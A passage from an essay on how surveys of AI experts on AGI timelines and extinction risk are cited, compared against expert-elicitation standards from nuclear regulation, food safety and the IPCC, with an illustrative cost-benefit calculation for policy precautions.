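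RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written mainly for US decision-makers, does better by giving both the 2047 date for HLMI and the 2116 date for FAOL, and warning that framing affects the answers. It also reports the spread in one of LEAP's forecasts: a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

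But RAND's researchers got the definitions wrong. In one chapter they attach Müller and Bostrom's wording, about doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", to the ESPAI date. That is a far easier target than ESPAI's, which is doing every task better and more cheaply. They also say that FAOL requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A reader would conclude that businesses need the 69 years between the dates to adopt the machines, but nobody has explained the gap. Language models did most of the drafting, and RAND lists conflating distinct concepts among the errors its reviewers had to correct.

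### Which figures reach the headlines

Many news stories about the 2023 survey dropped the word "disempowerment". The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) also added a condition, reporting that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an extinction-level event if AI became smarter than humans. The question behind the 5% median was about "future AI advances" of any kind. The newspaper may have confused it with the one in which respondents had to assume HLMI. A reader who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist would then reduce the 5%, even though respondents had already allowed for that doubt.

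Sceptical headlines can go too far as well. Scientific American wrote in its headline that the survey "exaggerates" the risks, but in the line underneath only that it "may have been biased". The researchers interviewed for the article gave good reasons to question the survey's wording and sample, but none of them showed that the true risk is below 5%.

Academics choose among the results too. In a small sample of articles that Tom Adamczewski checked for AI Impacts, most of those that gave a date gave only the one for HLMI. One was about interest rates, where the choice could matter a great deal. A 30-year bond issued in 2023 would still be paying interest in 2047, the HLMI date, but would mature more than sixty years before 2116, the date for full automation of labor. These academics may have preferred the more dramatic date or just repeated the one they had seen elsewhere.

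By September 2026, the estimates in the news often came from individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", meaning better methods of making AI do what its developers intend. This is one well-informed person's conditional prediction. Journalists look for people with striking views, so such quotations can't replace a survey, even when many are collected.

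### Rules from fields with longer practice

Nuclear regulators learned in the 1980s how much the procedure for consulting experts can affect the answer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute separately asked experts about earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and their average estimates for many sites were far apart. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts had an especially large effect on its averages. A committee set up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others concluded in 1997 that the differences came largely from procedure rather than seismology.

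The committee described four levels of study, with more elaborate procedures for more important and more disputed questions. At the upper levels, experts examine the evidence together in workshops, and a panel of reviewers follows the work from the start. The experts must also evaluate the whole range of views that the evidence could support, not just defend their own theories.

The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert knowledge elicitation covers questions for which data are missing, such as how far a plant disease might spread. It recommends that analysts ask about a quantity precise enough to measure in principle, choose experts according to a written profile, give them a summary of the evidence, and document each step. One group defines the problem and another questions the experts. The guidance offers three methods: Cooke's, Delphi, and the Sheffield method, in which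 the experts discuss the question as a group and agree on the probability distribution that an impartial observer would hold after listening to them.

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave similar advice in the 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*. Analysts should use elicitation only when the available research can't support a decision in time, and should spend months developing the questions. Morgan warns against treating an elicitation as an opinion poll, because the aim is to cover the range of serious views, and the number of experts who hold each view may not matter much. If experts disagree because they have different theories of how something works, averaging their answers can hide what a decision-maker most needs to know. It is better to run the analysis separately with each expert's answers to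 see whether the conclusion changes.

In its 2010 guidance on reporting uncertainty, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" as at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1%. Authors rate their confidence separately, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", according to the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. If they give a probability without a confidence rating, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

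Newspapers break this last rule whenever they print 5% on its own. An IPCC author would probably have low confidence in 5% as an estimate of the danger, because there is little direct evidence and experts disagree. The same author could be much more confident that the typical respondent in 2023 answered about 5% to 10%.

### ESPAI and LEAP by these standards

| Rule | ESPAI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
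| Ask about something people can later check | Possible for tasks, but hard for "severe disempowerment" | Most questions have rules for deciding who was right |
| Give experts time and evidence | Half of the respondents took 16 minutes or less | Most questions include background data, and the median expert took 44 minutes |
| Record the experts' reasons | Only a random subset got open-ended questions | Panelists write explanations and can win prizes for them |
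| Test the experts' accuracy | No seed questions | The institute can score many forecasts within a few years |
| Show disagreement | Individual answers are public, but headline figures hide the spread | Reports separate disagreement from each expert's own uncertainty |

LEAP comes closer on every row. But its scenario question shows that even a careful organisation can write a question that people misread. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by asking test respondents to think aloud while taking the survey. That should catch many misunderstandings, though it left "disempowerment" without a precise meaning.

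One weakness of ESPAI is that outside review comes after the survey has been run. AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025. Journal reviewers can correct an analysis, but they can't reword a question that thousands of people have already answered. Nuclear regulators bring reviewers in at the start for this reason.

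Critics also question the survey's funding. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, some of which had supported campaigns about existential risk. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that much of the survey's funding goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce bias to please the funders. This answers the charge of deliberate distortion well, but is less convincing against the worry that people interested in extinction will write more questions about it. That worry is one reason to have someone else define the problem.

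These standards are for small panels that estimate a quantity for a particular decision. ESPAI is a fairly careful opinion survey, so it would be unfair to call it a failed elicitation, but it is a mistake to use its median as if it came from a nuclear safety study. The PauseAI article does something like this when it compares extinction estimates with a roughly one in ten million chance of a nuclear plant meltdown. Engineers calculate meltdown risks from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and use expert judgment to fill the gaps.

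### A decision at 0.38%, 3% and 5%

Morgan's advice to try each expert's answer separately is easy to apply to AI. Three figures often come up in debates about extinction: the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, the XPT AI experts' 3% and ESPAI's 5%.

Suppose a country of 60 million people is considering three precautions. It values each life at $5 million, so the loss of everyone would cost $300 trillion. A precaution is worth its cost if

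p × r × $300 trillion > cost,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution and r is the share of that probability it removes. The costs and effects below are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 0.38% | Benefit at 3% | Benefit at 5% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | $6 billion | 1% | $11 billion | $90 billion | $150 billion | 0.2% |
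| Licensing | $150 billion | 5% | $57 billion | $450 billion | $750 billion | 1% |
| Long pause | $1.2 trillion | 10% | $114 billion | $900 billion | $1.5 trillion | 4% |

The safety tests are worth their cost at all three probability estimates, so ministers don't need to settle which is right. They could instead check whether the tests would work.

Licensing fails at 0.38% and passes at 3% and 5%, so the disagreement matters here, but ministers can average the estimates instead of deciding who is right. Giving the 5% figure one fifth of the weight and the 0.38% figure four fifths produces an average of about 1.3%, above the break-even point of 1%. Licensing passes as long as the 5% figure gets at least about 13% of the weight, so a minister who opposes it on these grounds would have to be very sure that the superforecasters' 0.38% is right.

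The calculation supports the long pause at 5% but not at 3%, and no survey of AI is precise enough to support a decision that depends on this difference. Much of the difference may come from the surveys' varying definitions and deadlines. The calculation also assumes that everyone dies. If part of the 5% is for futures in which people survive but are disempowered, the $1.5 trillion is too high unless the country considers that outcome just as bad.

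The effect of a precaution matters as much as the probability. If the safety tests remove only 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, their break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 2%, and they don't break even at the superforecasters' figure. ESPAI's extinction questions don't cover how much any policy would reduce the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* criticizes this kind of gap, noting that a forecast of a 20% chance gives a decision-maker little information about whether a given action would change that chance.

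Some newer questions come closer to estimating a policy's effect. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about several kinds of harm under stated scenarios of AI progress, partly to estimate how much risk rapid progress adds. That still isn't the effect of a policy. A licensing law might make AI safer without slowing it, or it might slow progress but leave the most dangerous systems as risky as before.

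Whose lives a country counts can matter more than all of this. If it also counted the lives of the roughly eight billion people in other countries, and its costs stayed the same, the break-even probability for the long pause would fall from 4% to about 0.03%. All three precautions would then pass at every figure. But other countries would also lose a lot from a worldwide pause, including any lives they could have saved with AI-designed medicines.

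Two ministers can agree on the size of a risk and still vote differently if they would tolerate different amounts of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced a survey of US national security professionals that compared their estimates of the risk with how much risk they would tolerate. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This comparison is closer to a policy judgment than a probability alone is, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

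RAND's review recommends using forecasts to choose scenarios, which would avoid much of the arithmetic. Defence planners do something similar when they prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners would decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own or doing more than half of AI research. This approach works well for cheap preparations and for plans that governments can revise. Planners would still need some probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for and how much to spend on each.

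### A citation written out in full

A typical sentence in a policy paper might be "Experts expect human-level AI by 2047." A full version would be:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 people it reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. Of those who named the year when the chance would reach 50%, the middle 70% gave dates between 2030 and 2073. The question's format affected the forecast, with answers given as years implying 2040 and answers given as probabilities implying 2057. Other respondents, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a combined date of 2116.

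This is too long for a speech, but it would fit in a footnote or a box. A writer with room for one sentence could say, "In a 2023 survey with a 15% response rate, AI researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a similar question about occupations gave 2116." If that is still too long, the writer can drop the response rate but should keep the second date, because the 69-year gap is a known problem with the answers, while the effect of the missing replies is uncertain.

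For AI Impacts, Adamczewski suggests wording that merges the two questions. In the shortest version, experts consider full automation "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". The range discourages people from planning around a single year, but readers may mistake it for the range of experts' opinions. It runs from the year when the combined forecast reaches a 20% chance to the year when it reaches 80%. Adamczewski's longer version also gives the range of the middle half of experts' forecasts, which is worth keeping. As Grace points out, predictions that differ so much can't all be close to the truth, so most individual experts must be fairly inaccurate, however accurate the combined forecast is.

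The extinction figure needs the same detail. "Researchers say there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe us out" could become "In a 2023 survey with a 15% response rate, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question mentioned an inability to control AI." A decision-maker doing a cost-benefit calculation would also want the mean for the first question, which was 16.2%.

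### Whether to cite the numbers at all

Some critics think that no amount of context would help. Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague ideas about extinction are dangerous because they distract from more urgent problems that AI is already causing. Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risks in any depth, and would rather see funding for careful research. Another worry is that a percentage sign makes a guess look like a measurement, and people will probably remember the 5% much longer than the footnote.

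Grace replies that any policy, including doing nothing, rests on guesses. This shows that governments need some estimate, but not that they need ESPAI's. For estimating how much AI helps ransomware gangs, for example, a detailed model with expert estimates for each step is probably a better guide than a survey of people who mostly don't work on cybercrime. For extinction, there may be nothing much better than a survey, which is a reason to use several sources and see whether the decision changes depending on the source.

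In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says that it is often better to respond to the forecasts with urgent, more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. Dietterich also wants that analysis, but the two disagree about whether publishing the numbers helps bring it about or distracts from it. Nobody seems to have tested which it does.

Leaving out survey figures wouldn't stop people from saying "most experts think", as the speaker in the PauseAI article did, but it would make it harder to show that they were wrong. Anyone can compare that claim with ESPAI because AI Impacts publishes the questions and the answers. If a minister says that at least half of the researchers who answered a 2023 question put the risk at 5% or more, her opponents can check it, whereas nobody can check a claim that the risk is 5%.
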